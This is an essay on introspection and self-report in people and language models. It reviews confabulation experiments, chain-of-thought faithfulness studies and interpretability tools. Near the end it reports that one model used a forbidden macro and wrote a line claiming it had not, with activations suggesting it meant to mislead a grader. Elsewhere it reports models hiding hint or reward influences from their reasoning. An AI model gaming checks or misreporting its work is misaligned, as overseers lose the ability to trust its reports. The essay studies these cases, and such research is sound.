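# Introspective Reliability and Preference Consistency in Language Models

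## What introspective reports and preferences are, in people and in language models

People and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) both make statements about their own reasons and preferences, and both get some of them wrong in similar ways. A shopper may pick a pair of stockings because of its position in the display but say it was the fabric, just as a language model may pick an answer because of its label, "A" or "B", but cite the content. The error is the same, but it is harder to tell whether it has the same cause, because completely different processes can produce the same statement.

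An introspective report is a statement by a person or a model about its own states, reasons or preferences. A shopper who says "I chose these for the fabric" is giving an introspective report, whether the shopper looked inward, guessed, or repeated a stock phrase. Confabulation is a sincere-sounding but false account of one's own reasons or past, given without intent to deceive, such as the shopper's statement if the fabric wasn't the real reason.

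Privileged access is information about one's own states that an outsider with the same observable evidence does not have. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), the philosopher Alex Byrne divides this idea into two properties, neither of which entails the other. He calls access "privileged" if people are more reliable about their own minds than about other people's, and "peculiar" if they have a method of learning about their own minds that works on nobody else's.

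Preferences also come in two kinds. A stated preference is what a subject says it prefers, and a revealed preference is what its choices show it prefers. Someone who says they care only about quality but always buys the cheapest option has a stated preference that conflicts with their revealed one.

### Three accounts of self-knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), most philosophers reserve the word "introspection" for a process that concerns mental states, works only on one's own mind, and reaches only the present or the very recent past. A person who works out from a mirror that they are angry is not introspecting, because anyone else in the room could use the same method. Philosophers disagree about what the introspective process is, which matters here because each account implies that people will go wrong in different places.

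On the first account, the mind monitors itself. David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". The scan is separate from the state it detects and linked to it only causally, so the scan can go wrong. Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a simple version of this, a "Monitoring Mechanism" that copies a stored belief, such as *it is raining*, puts the copy inside the frame "I believe that ...", and stores the result as a new belief. The mechanism handles desires in the same way.

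The device only detects states. According to Nichols and Stich, people work out what those states cause by using the same everyday psychological theory they apply to each other. Their account therefore predicts that people will usually be right that they want the stockings but often wrong about why.

Nichols and Stich support the monitor by citing an experiment in which people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Afterwards the subjects reported having run through part of the alphabet in their heads, and the number of letters they recalled correlated with their reaction times. They had shown almost no behaviour from which they could have inferred this, which is decent evidence that some reports draw on more than self-observation. However, the theory also allows everyday psychology to produce statements like "I believe that p", and it does not specify which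 source determines the report when the two conflict. A defender can therefore attribute almost any mistaken self-report to everyday psychology instead of the monitor.

The second account doesn't posit a monitor. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* dates to 1965, holds that people learn about their attitudes partly by observing their own behavior and its circumstances, and that they rely on this more when internal cues are weak. The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011) goes further, arguing in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* that people use a single "mindreading" faculty to interpret both themselves and others. On this view, people have evidence about themselves that others lack, in their inner speech and mental images, but they interpret it the same way they interpret a stranger's remarks. Errors about oneself should therefore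 parallel errors about other people.

His main evidence is a set of experiments on essay writing. Experimenters get students who oppose a rise in tuition fees to write an essay in favour of one. Some students are left thinking they had little choice. Others sign a statement that they took part freely, and only these students later report weaker opposition, or even support, although their essays are no better argued. If the experimenter asks how important the issue is before asking for their position on it, the students call it unimportant and report their opposition unchanged.

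Carruthers thinks people pick whichever available answer relieves their discomfort, then believe it because they hear themselves give it. If they could have looked up their old belief, they would have noticed that they were lying, which should have made them feel worse. This is a strong argument against any view on which people can always consult their beliefs, but a weaker one for the claim that self-knowledge is no better than knowledge of others. In a reply published beneath the essay, one philosopher points out that traditional theorists already accept mistakes such as self-deception, and that what matters is whether people judge themselves more accurately than they judge others. Counting people's errors can't settle that without also giving an outsider the same task.

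The third account has people look at the world. Gareth Evans observed that to answer "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" a person considers exactly what they would consider if the question were whether there will be one. On Byrne's version the person makes a one-step inference:

> p
> therefore, I believe that p

Inferring "I believe that p" from p is bad logic, because many truths are believed by no one. But anyone who infers from a premise already believes it, so their conclusion about their own belief is true even when p is false. Byrne calls the inference "strongly self-verifying". Errors about what one currently believes should therefore be rare. The method doesn't work for anyone else's beliefs, which would explain why people know their own beliefs in a way they can't know other people's.

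Preferences are less protected from error. In a review of Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, Peterson (2018) gives the matching rule for wants, which is to believe that you want to do something if doing it is a desirable option. A person can judge a salad desirable and not want it, so following this rule does not guarantee a true answer. *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* (Gertler, 2011) raises a second problem, that considering the question afresh may create a new belief instead of finding the old one. The student who now says that higher fees are tolerable might be correctly reporting an opinion formed a second earlier. Carruthers thinks a mere question could not plausibly produce a new belief in these experiments, but on the outward-looking account that is roughly what such questions do.

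All three accounts can explain the shopper's answer. Someone whose inner monitor detects only states has to guess at the causes of a choice. Someone who interprets their own behavior gives the reason any observer would give. Someone who looks outward examines the stockings and finds that the fabric is nice. So a confabulated reason alone doesn't show which process produced it, even within one species. The accounts differ on reports of the attitudes themselves, and on whether an outsider with the same evidence would make the same mistake. All three may be partly right, since people probably use several methods depending on the question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests.

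### How a language model produces a report about itself

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers, revises them in a series of layers, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, or hidden states. Software draws one token using the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model answers questions about itself through the same process. When a user asks why it chose B, the model continues a text that contains the options, the letter B and the question.

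How a model continues a text depends heavily on its training. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, code and web pages. People wrote much of this text, and they often explain themselves in writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes the result as a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, whether or not the model is one. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini reported brainstorming, jotting down phrases and reading the poem aloud several times, although it had not read anything aloud. The description fits a human poet, and imitation of human poets is by far its most likely source.

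After a model has learned to predict text, post-training shapes it into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample dialogues in which an assistant answers well. They then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts people would rate highly. This stage rewards self-descriptions for how they read, because the ratings are based on the text and not on any check of the model's internal states.

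Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how these stages affect self-descriptions in Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers have published training data and intermediate versions. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the sample dialogues, which for OLMo 2 contained about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Training on the dialogues made the models speak in the first person as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed the remaining claims to be conscious. Much of the effect vanished when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks each speaker's turn. She concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The models she studied are tiny by current standards, at 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, so the details may not carry over to large assistants,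 but the general point about what raters can see does.

Knowing where a sentence came from shows that a model *could* produce it without consulting its internal states, but not that models never consult them. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, reject five objections to machine introspection, including the distorting effect of reinforcement learning, and argue that models might even become better introspectors than people. That goes far beyond the evidence. Lindsey, whose experiments find some introspective ability, writes that failures "remain the norm".

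Within a conversation, a model can get information about what it has just done from the transcript and from the activations computed while it processed the earlier text, which it can use when generating later tokens. A model that has produced several bizarre answers can reread them and conclude that something is wrong, as any reader could. Only using the activations resembles introspection. In ordinary use, the text and the model's fixed weights together determine the activations, so a correct answer about an internal state may also be one that could be inferred from the text. To separate the two sources, an experimenter has to change the activations without changing the text.

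A model can also describe itself accurately without introspecting. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but Lindsey points out that this may be only because its developers trained it to say so. He says a report has *grounding* if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

### A thin and a thick definition of machine introspection

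Comșa and Shanahan propose a thin definition, under which a model introspects when it correctly describes one of its own internal states or mechanisms and that state or mechanism helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, favor a thick one, under which introspection is a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than a third party could obtain it with the same amount of computation or less.

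The dispute began with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model's next token is chosen. A model can't read the setting directly, but it can write a few sentences, notice that they are wild or conventional, and infer that the setting is high or low. Comșa and Shanahan accept a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the answer. Song and colleagues compare the model to a patient whose temperature is taken while they sleep, and who wakes, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is true and the fever caused it, but the doctor could have learned the same thing from the thermometer. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects on similar grounds that such reports rest on public text, which would support a judgement about some other system just as well.

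The thick definition is more useful for deciding whether to ask a model anything, because an answer meets it only if it adds to what an observer could work out with as little effort. Without the condition about effort, no model could ever count as introspecting, since someone with all of a model's weights could in principle compute any of its states. A person who knows their own mind by interpretation, as Carruthers describes, would probably still meet the thick definition at times, because nobody else can easily observe that person's inner speech. The thin definition is still useful for studying mechanism, since any account of introspection needs at least a causal link from state to report.

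### Why reliable reports and consistent preferences are different things

A preference is a standing tendency, so reporting one differs from reporting a current internal state. *Introspection Adapters (2026)* calls the first kind of report "trait introspection" and the second "state introspection". Preference reports have the added problem that there may be no stable preference to report.

Preferences are consistent to the extent that a subject picks the same option when a question is repeated or its options are reordered. Introspective reports are reliable to the extent that they match the subject's choices, and a subject can have either property without the other.

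| | The report matches the choices | The report does not match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices are consistent** | A model late in training: its choices follow the trained preferences (correlation 0.92) and its reports follow its choices (0.83) | The same model earlier: its choices already follow the trained preferences (0.82), but its reports barely follow its choices (0.25) |
| **Choices are inconsistent** | A diner orders fish and steak about equally often from the same menu, and says "I have no settled favourite" | A model picks whichever option comes first, so its pick changes with the order, and it reports a firm preference for one of them |

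The lower two cases are invented. The upper two come from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, in which Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had randomly generated weights on five attributes of a product. Gregor Samsa, for example, was choosing a washing machine, and his attributes included noise and price. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained the model's choices, asked the model in a separate conversation to state the weights as numbers, and correlated the stated weights with the estimated ones.

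Choices that track one fixed set of weights this closely must largely agree with each other, so the early version of the model already had consistent preferences in the relevant sense, but it couldn't report them. It gained that ability later, without any training on reports. Smaller models in the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned the choices well, but their final reports correlated negatively with those choices. The model was choosing for characters, though, and reporting Samsa's preferences among washing machines may not work like reporting its own preferences.

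The lower row matters most for the shopper and the label-following model. If position or label drives the choice, the subject may have no preference between the options to report, and the diner's answer is the honest one. A subject can give the same firm answer every time and still be wrong. *Don't Ask (2026)* cites findings that models trained to act as assistants give stable, human-like descriptions of their own personalities that do not match how they behave.

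## Studies that plant a hidden cause and then ask for reasons

To show that a stated reason is false, a researcher has to know the true reason, and the surest way to know it is to introduce it deliberately. The researcher changes one detail of a situation for some subjects but not others. If the two groups behave differently, the change caused the difference. The researcher then asks the subjects why they acted as they did and checks whether their answers mention the detail.

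Researchers can also plant a detail that has no effect on behaviour. Someone who can observe the causes of their own behaviour should name the detail that influenced them and dismiss the one that didn't. Someone who guesses from what usually influences people will miss causes that sound unlikely and credit those that sound likely, whether or not they had any effect.

### Stockings, cords, pills and word pairs

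*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed much of the human evidence and added new experiments. In the most famous one, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so each would have drawn about a quarter of the choices if position had no effect. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) reports the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, citing a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

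The experimenters discovered the effect of position by accident, after trying and failing to sway choices with smell. The effect also varies widely. Nakajima and colleagues found that Japanese supermarket shoppers favoured the right-hand rows of identical goods, whereas an earlier study in California found a preference for the middle. In a mock shop, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to pick goods with the other hand. People using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row and 8% from the leftmost, and people using their left hand showed almost exactly the reverse. So "position" stands for whatever process links a place in the row to a choice, and that process may differ between shops.

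The shoppers' denials that position influenced them are hard to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that if so, the interviewer asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers would have decided by comparing each pair with the one before, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. Their denials could then be true, and nobody asked them about the comparisons.

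*Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from 2025, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. Suppose the last pair felt softer to a shopper because it came last. "It felt softer" would accurately report the impression behind the choice, even though the shopper didn't know what produced it. The stocking study is good evidence that people don't know where their impressions come from, but much weaker evidence that they don't know which impression they acted on.

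Norman Maier's 1931 experiment is less open to this objection. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most people could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." One psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

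Maier also used a false clue, a weight twirled on a cord, which he had shown to be no help. The participants who saw the twirling weight first and the swinging cord later all credited the weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the third of participants who named the right clue may not have introspected. These participants may have searched their memory of the room for something that could plausibly have helped, and chosen the right clue because nothing else seemed more plausible.

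In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, subjects took electric shocks of rising strength. Some had first taken a placebo after being told it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are also the usual symptoms of being shocked. The experimenters expected these subjects to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. They accepted four times as much current as subjects who could blame only the shock. In interviews afterwards, only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical subject guessed that building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks. When the interviewer explained the theory, subjects tended to find it interesting and likely to be true of other people.

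But perhaps the nine subjects were right about themselves, and the theory about blaming the pill is wrong. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller point out that theories of this kind predicted changes in how people explained their own feelings, that these changes had shown up in behaviour but not in what people reported, and that claiming people lacked introspective access conveniently rescued the theories. Nisbett and Wilson answer that the pill made a difference somehow, and the subjects' accounts left it out altogether. I think that answer holds for the pill as a cause, but it means they can no longer claim to have shown that the subjects were wrong about their thoughts.

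A difference between group averages shows that the pill affected the group, but not which of the 12 people it affected. This was one of Smith and Miller's objections, as summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). A fourfold difference makes it hard to believe that nine of the 12 were unaffected, although a few very tolerant people can raise an average a lot.

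The same problem is large enough to measure in another of the 1977 experiments, in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising the relevant pair doubled the share who gave the target answer (here the brand Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. Almost nobody mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and students instead gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the target after memorising the pair would have given it anyway, and for them such a reason may well be the true explanation.

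When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. For each of the eight target words, the experimenters divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for at least one word, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue could account for. Students who said the pairs had probably affected them were apparently no better at detecting the effect than students who said they had not.

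### Causes that had no effect, and when to trust a report

People also said they were influenced by details that had no detectable effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib changed the reported emotional impact by no more than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had added to the impact. In another experiment, a power saw ran in the corridor during a film. It had no detectable effect on ratings of the film, but 55% of the viewers said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. When the picture was badly focused, only 27% made the same mistake. Nisbett and Wilson call the focus result their one case of reasonably good accuracy.

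Some of this may be politeness. The experimenter apologised for the conditions before asking about them, which encourages viewers to agree that the noise was a nuisance. Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that the evidence does not hold up after accounting for such cues about the answer an experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that the cues might have contributed, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but this is less damaging than it sounds because they predicted the effects no better than their subjects reported them.

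Their theory is harder to defend than their data. They hold that people explain their own behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, and that these explanations are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Accurate and inaccurate reports therefore both count in favour of the theory. Smith and Miller call it unfalsifiable for similar reasons. They also reanalysed one of the related studies, found clear signs of access to mental processes, and recommended asking *when* people have access instead of whether they do.

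Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon offered the best-known answer to that question. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, they distinguished between reporting information that a person was attending to during a task and explaining the task, which takes further inference. A person multiplying can say "six times seven, forty-two, carry the four" aloud because they are already attending to those items. To answer "Why did you pick that pair?", a person has to come up with a theory. A later meta-analysis of 94 studies supports the distinction. Thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but instructions to describe or explain one's thinking changed performance, which suggests that explaining is an additional task.

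The experiments above all collect explanations after the event, which is the unreliable kind, so they provide little evidence about running commentary. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people might do better if someone interrupted them mid-process or told them in advance to pay attention.

### A patient who could not have known

Split-brain patients provide a cleaner case than any of these, because surgery has cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw and a snow scene at the same time. The claw went to the left hemisphere, which controls speech, and the snow scene went to the right. When they asked him to point to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snow scene, but when they asked why he had chosen it, he said it was for cleaning out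 the chicken shed.

The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and the left hand's choice but not the snow, so embarrassment, politeness and forgetting can't explain the patient's answer. The experimenters also knew what prompted this particular choice, which avoids the problem with group averages. The patient invented a reason on the spot and gave it as an ordinary explanation, which is confabulation in the strict sense. Gazzaniga attributed it to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere and thought the same system supplies everyone's sense of why they act.

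That last step needs more evidence, because the case shows that a brain can produce a fluent reason with no information about the cause, but not how often an intact brain does so. Newell and Shanks argue more generally that psychologists have given unconscious influences too large a role in decision making, partly because their tests of awareness were weak. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the tests limit the evidence, but reply that the review understates the evidence that remains and that the way minds are organised makes gaps between thinking and reporting likely. The patient and Maier's false clue seem to me enough to establish the narrower claim that people can sincerely give a wrong reason.

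### Hints planted in a model's prompt

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question many times, with and without a planted cause such as a hint, in separate conversations so that nothing carries over. If the model reliably answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed the answer to that question. This mostly removes Smith and Miller's complaint about group averages. Researchers usually look for the stated reason in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

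Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early study of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete. They gave each model worked multiple-choice examples before the real question, and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)" to the real question too, and wrote reasoning that supported the answer without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, planted biases of this general kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. As with the stockings, an option's position influenced the choice, but the explanation was about its content.

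Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to write long chains of thought. They added hints to exam questions, for example a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, and looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Other researchers had already found that cutting a chain of thought short, or inserting mistakes into it, often left the answer unchanged. So the answer does not always depend on the written steps.

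A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did something similar in a small test by Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked it for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When the researchers added a line of code to the prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers describe this behaviour as brittle, meaning it depends heavily on the exact prompt.

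| Study | Planted cause | Effect on behaviour | How often subjects named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Place in the row | 40% chose the rightmost pair, 12% the leftmost | Never unprompted; nearly all denied it when asked |
| Two cords | A cord set swinging | Solution typically within 45 seconds | Slightly under a third, after probing |
| Pill and shocks | A pill blamed for the symptoms | Four times the current accepted | 3 of 12, when asked |
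| Word pairs | A memorised pair | Target answers rose from 10% to 20% | Almost never unprompted; about a third when asked |
| Hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A hint in the prompt | Only switched answers counted | 25%, unprompted |
| Hints, DeepSeek R1 | A hint in the prompt | Only switched answers counted | 39%, unprompted |
| Odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 | A reward for even numbers | From always odd to almost always even | Never, but nobody asked |

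The studies differ too much for the last column to serve as a ranking. The two reasoning models mentioned the cause unprompted more often than the shoppers or the word-pair students did, but a professor's opinion is a far more obvious influence than an item's place in a row, and the hint was still in the models' context while they wrote. A chain of thought is also written to reach an answer, not to explain a past choice, so failing to mention the hint is an omission rather than a false statement. The Opus 4.6 result is even weaker evidence about self-report, because the user asked for a number and not for a reason.

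### When the stated method is not the method used

Researchers can sometimes find out how a model reached an answer by tracing its computation, without planting a cause. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to which others and to the output. Šekrst and Geld give the example of asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph is credible because the effect of this change matched what it implied.

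The same Anthropic research from 2025 traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum. Another computes the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The two results combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, and carry the 1.

This looks like the clearest counterpart in models to the human cases. The model learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its sums came out right, and it learned to describe addition from text in which people explain the schoolbook method. Nothing in either process required the description to match the computation. Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits surprisingly well, since the model gives the explanation that anybody would find plausible. Still, the question "how did you get that?" is ambiguous. Carrying the 1 is a correct justification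 for the answer 95, and is wrong only as an account of what happened inside the model.

The tracing is also limited because researchers draw the graph on a replacement model, which they train to imitate the original and build with readable parts. The replacement may compute its answers differently from the original. Changing a feature and observing the original model's output, as in the Dallas case, reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because the features still belong to the replacement.

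While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic found a case in which a stated source was wrong as well. Testers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Attribution graphs indicated that it had computed a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's output. The number was right, but a user would naturally have assumed it came from the tool.

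### Turning activations into text

Tracing takes a lot of work for each prompt. Checking a stated reason takes less work with Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, because it translates a model's activations directly into English. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The first writes a short description of a single activation, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds the activation accurately, with the aim of minimizing the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*.

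The finished systems recover 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, where always guessing the average would score 0%. This target does not require the text to be readable English, or to be true. To make the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the describing copy for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

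Describing a model's activations is useful for studying stated reasons because it doesn't require asking the model anything. In the odd-number test, the descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward, although the model's answer did not. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the old and new text, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. So the tool had detected something that influenced the model's choice but did not appear in its output.

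The descriptions also contain what looks like confabulation. They include false claims about the preceding text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training. For example, a description might name a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Broad themes are more often right than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning are wrong more or less often.

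Šekrst and Geld argue that this is built into the method. Take the description "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to identify the activation. The second half is a claim about what the activation does. If the activation can be reconstructed without that claim, the training score is the same whether the claim is true, false or missing. They compare the describing model to a witness whose description lets the police find a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did. They also object to publicity such as *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which Anthropic announced the method and wrote that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

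Šekrst and Geld's argument about the score seems right to me, and the method's inventors accept much of it. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and treating them as hypotheses, and they confirmed each of their case studies with another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent confirmation is easiest to get when it matters least, because if a model conceals a goal that nobody planted, there is no known answer to compare the description with. They doubt even the edited-reward result, because it shows that the state affects the choice but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

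When experimenters plant a cause, though, they have a known answer to check against. If a model omits a hint from its reasoning, an autoencoder can at least suggest whether the model still represented the hint when it chose its answer, and the experimenters can test this by altering the activation.

### Fluent explanations, and whether they help anyone

A subject can explain an error correctly and still be unable to avoid it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The teenager's answer was the most formal and hesitant, and the 45-year-old's was about ice-hockey tickets. In the basic test, four of the six models attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in at least half of their sessions, and DeepSeek V4 did so in 90%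 of its sessions.

DeepSeek V4 matched 23% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 33%, and stated an average confidence of 88%. It had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models. When Lee revealed the true ages and asked what had gone wrong, DeepSeek V4 named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, which shows that a model can diagnose its errors fluently after judging poorly. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of only 67%.

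The self-diagnosis may well be true, since associating formal writing with age would produce these errors. But any reader who saw the mistakes next to the true ages could have reached the same conclusion, so the explanation is not evidence of introspection. There was also no reason to expect it to improve the model's later answers, because each session started afresh. More tellingly, the three weakest models did no better when Lee reminded them beforehand that writers adapt their style to their audience. The study used only three texts on one topic, so it is weak evidence of how common these patterns are.

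A stated reason might help the person who hears it even if it is wrong about how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" A judge saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language-model judges. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker language-model judge and by about 15 for a stronger one.

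Chains of thought helped no more than justifications written after the answer, which is odd if the benefit comes from seeing how the model reached its answer. A simpler possibility is that explanations show what the model treats as true. If the model writes that laptops date from the 1980s, a judge can predict what it will say about Plato and laptops, however it reached its first answer. Comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate these possibilities, and someone else's justification of the same answer might help just as much.

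### Why a cause can be missing from an explanation

The planted-cause design establishes that a cause operated and that the subject didn't mention it, but there are at least four possible reasons for the omission. The subject may never have known about the cause, may have forgotten it, may have thought it irrelevant, or may have withheld it. Only some of these would make the explanation a confabulation.

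Of the human cases here, only the split-brain patient clearly had no access to the cause. In most of the others, the person may have forgotten it, and forgetting can be quick and complete. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, high-school students discussed school busing with a confederate whom the experimenters had prepared to argue against them. Most of the students who had supported busing opposed it afterwards. When asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered having always opposed it, even though they were reminded that the experimenters had those opinions on file. None of them said that the discussion had changed their mind. The experimenters could compare what each student said with that student's earlier answers, and experiments that secretly swap a person's choice allow the same kind of comparison.

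A model under test usually still has the hint in its prompt, so if it doesn't mention the hint, a more natural explanation than forgetting is that the hint seemed irrelevant. An exam answer is supposed to give reasons for thinking that B is correct, and exam answers don't give "the professor said so" as a reason. Asking the model directly about the hint would help to rule out that explanation, as the interviewer's question about position did for the shoppers. But it would also make the hint more conspicuous, and the model might then agree that the hint mattered, just as viewers agreed about the power saw.

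Withholding is the hardest explanation to exclude. People have motives to hide embarrassing causes. In experiments on emergencies, subjects insisted that the presence of other bystanders had not affected them, although people reliably helped less when others were present. Models may leave things out because training has rewarded answers that look good. Claude Mythos Preview, told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". Autoencoder descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. This suggests concealment, but Šekrst and Geld think the method can't support this kind of claim about purpose by itself.

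Finding the planted cause in a model's activations would show that the model had represented it, but not that the model could report its influence. In the word-pair experiment, nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they still attributed their answers to other things, such as the detergent their mothers used.

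## Studies that compare self-reports with an outside observer's guesses

Planting a cause is a good way to show that a stated reason is wrong. It is less useful when the reason is right, because people can be right by guessing. In the outside-observer control, which addresses this problem, someone else guesses the subject's states or reasons, and researchers score both sets of answers against the same facts.

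Accurate self-reports are evidence of privileged access only if they are more accurate than an outside observer's guesses. Suppose 100 people each buy a coat, and a researcher knows that 70 of them chose by price and 30 by colour. If all 100 say "price", they are right 70% of the time, but so is a stranger who guesses "price" for everyone because most people shop that way. Now suppose the true split is 50–50 and the shoppers are still right 70% of the time. The stranger is right only 50% of the time, so the shoppers' 20-point lead is evidence of privileged access, even though they are no more accurate than before.

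Equal scores are harder to interpret. If the subject and the observer both score 50% on a question with two possible answers, they did no better than chance. The subject may have no access to the facts, or may have misunderstood the question. If both score 97%, the subject may well be introspecting, but this could raise its score above the observer's by at most three points. If both score 70%, they may still be right about different cases. Suppose there are 100 cases. If both are wrong about the same 30, they are probably using the same evidence. If their errors are independent, both will be right in about 49 cases, and each will be right alone in about 21. The subject's 21 might come from private information or from luck.

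How much better a subject's self-reports do than an observer's guesses also depends on the observer. An observer who is bored or has seen less of the evidence is easier to outperform. Most arguments about these studies concern who the observer should be.

### People choosing homes and films

Nisbett and Wilson used outside observers in 1977. In the word-pair experiment with "ocean-moon" and Tide, outsiders' guesses about the influence of the pairs were much like the students' own reports. Both groups did poorly, since the students' reports barely tracked the effect. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, but the unnoticed influence of a memorised word is about the least likely case in which to find privileged access. Most decisions involve weighing things that people know they are considering.

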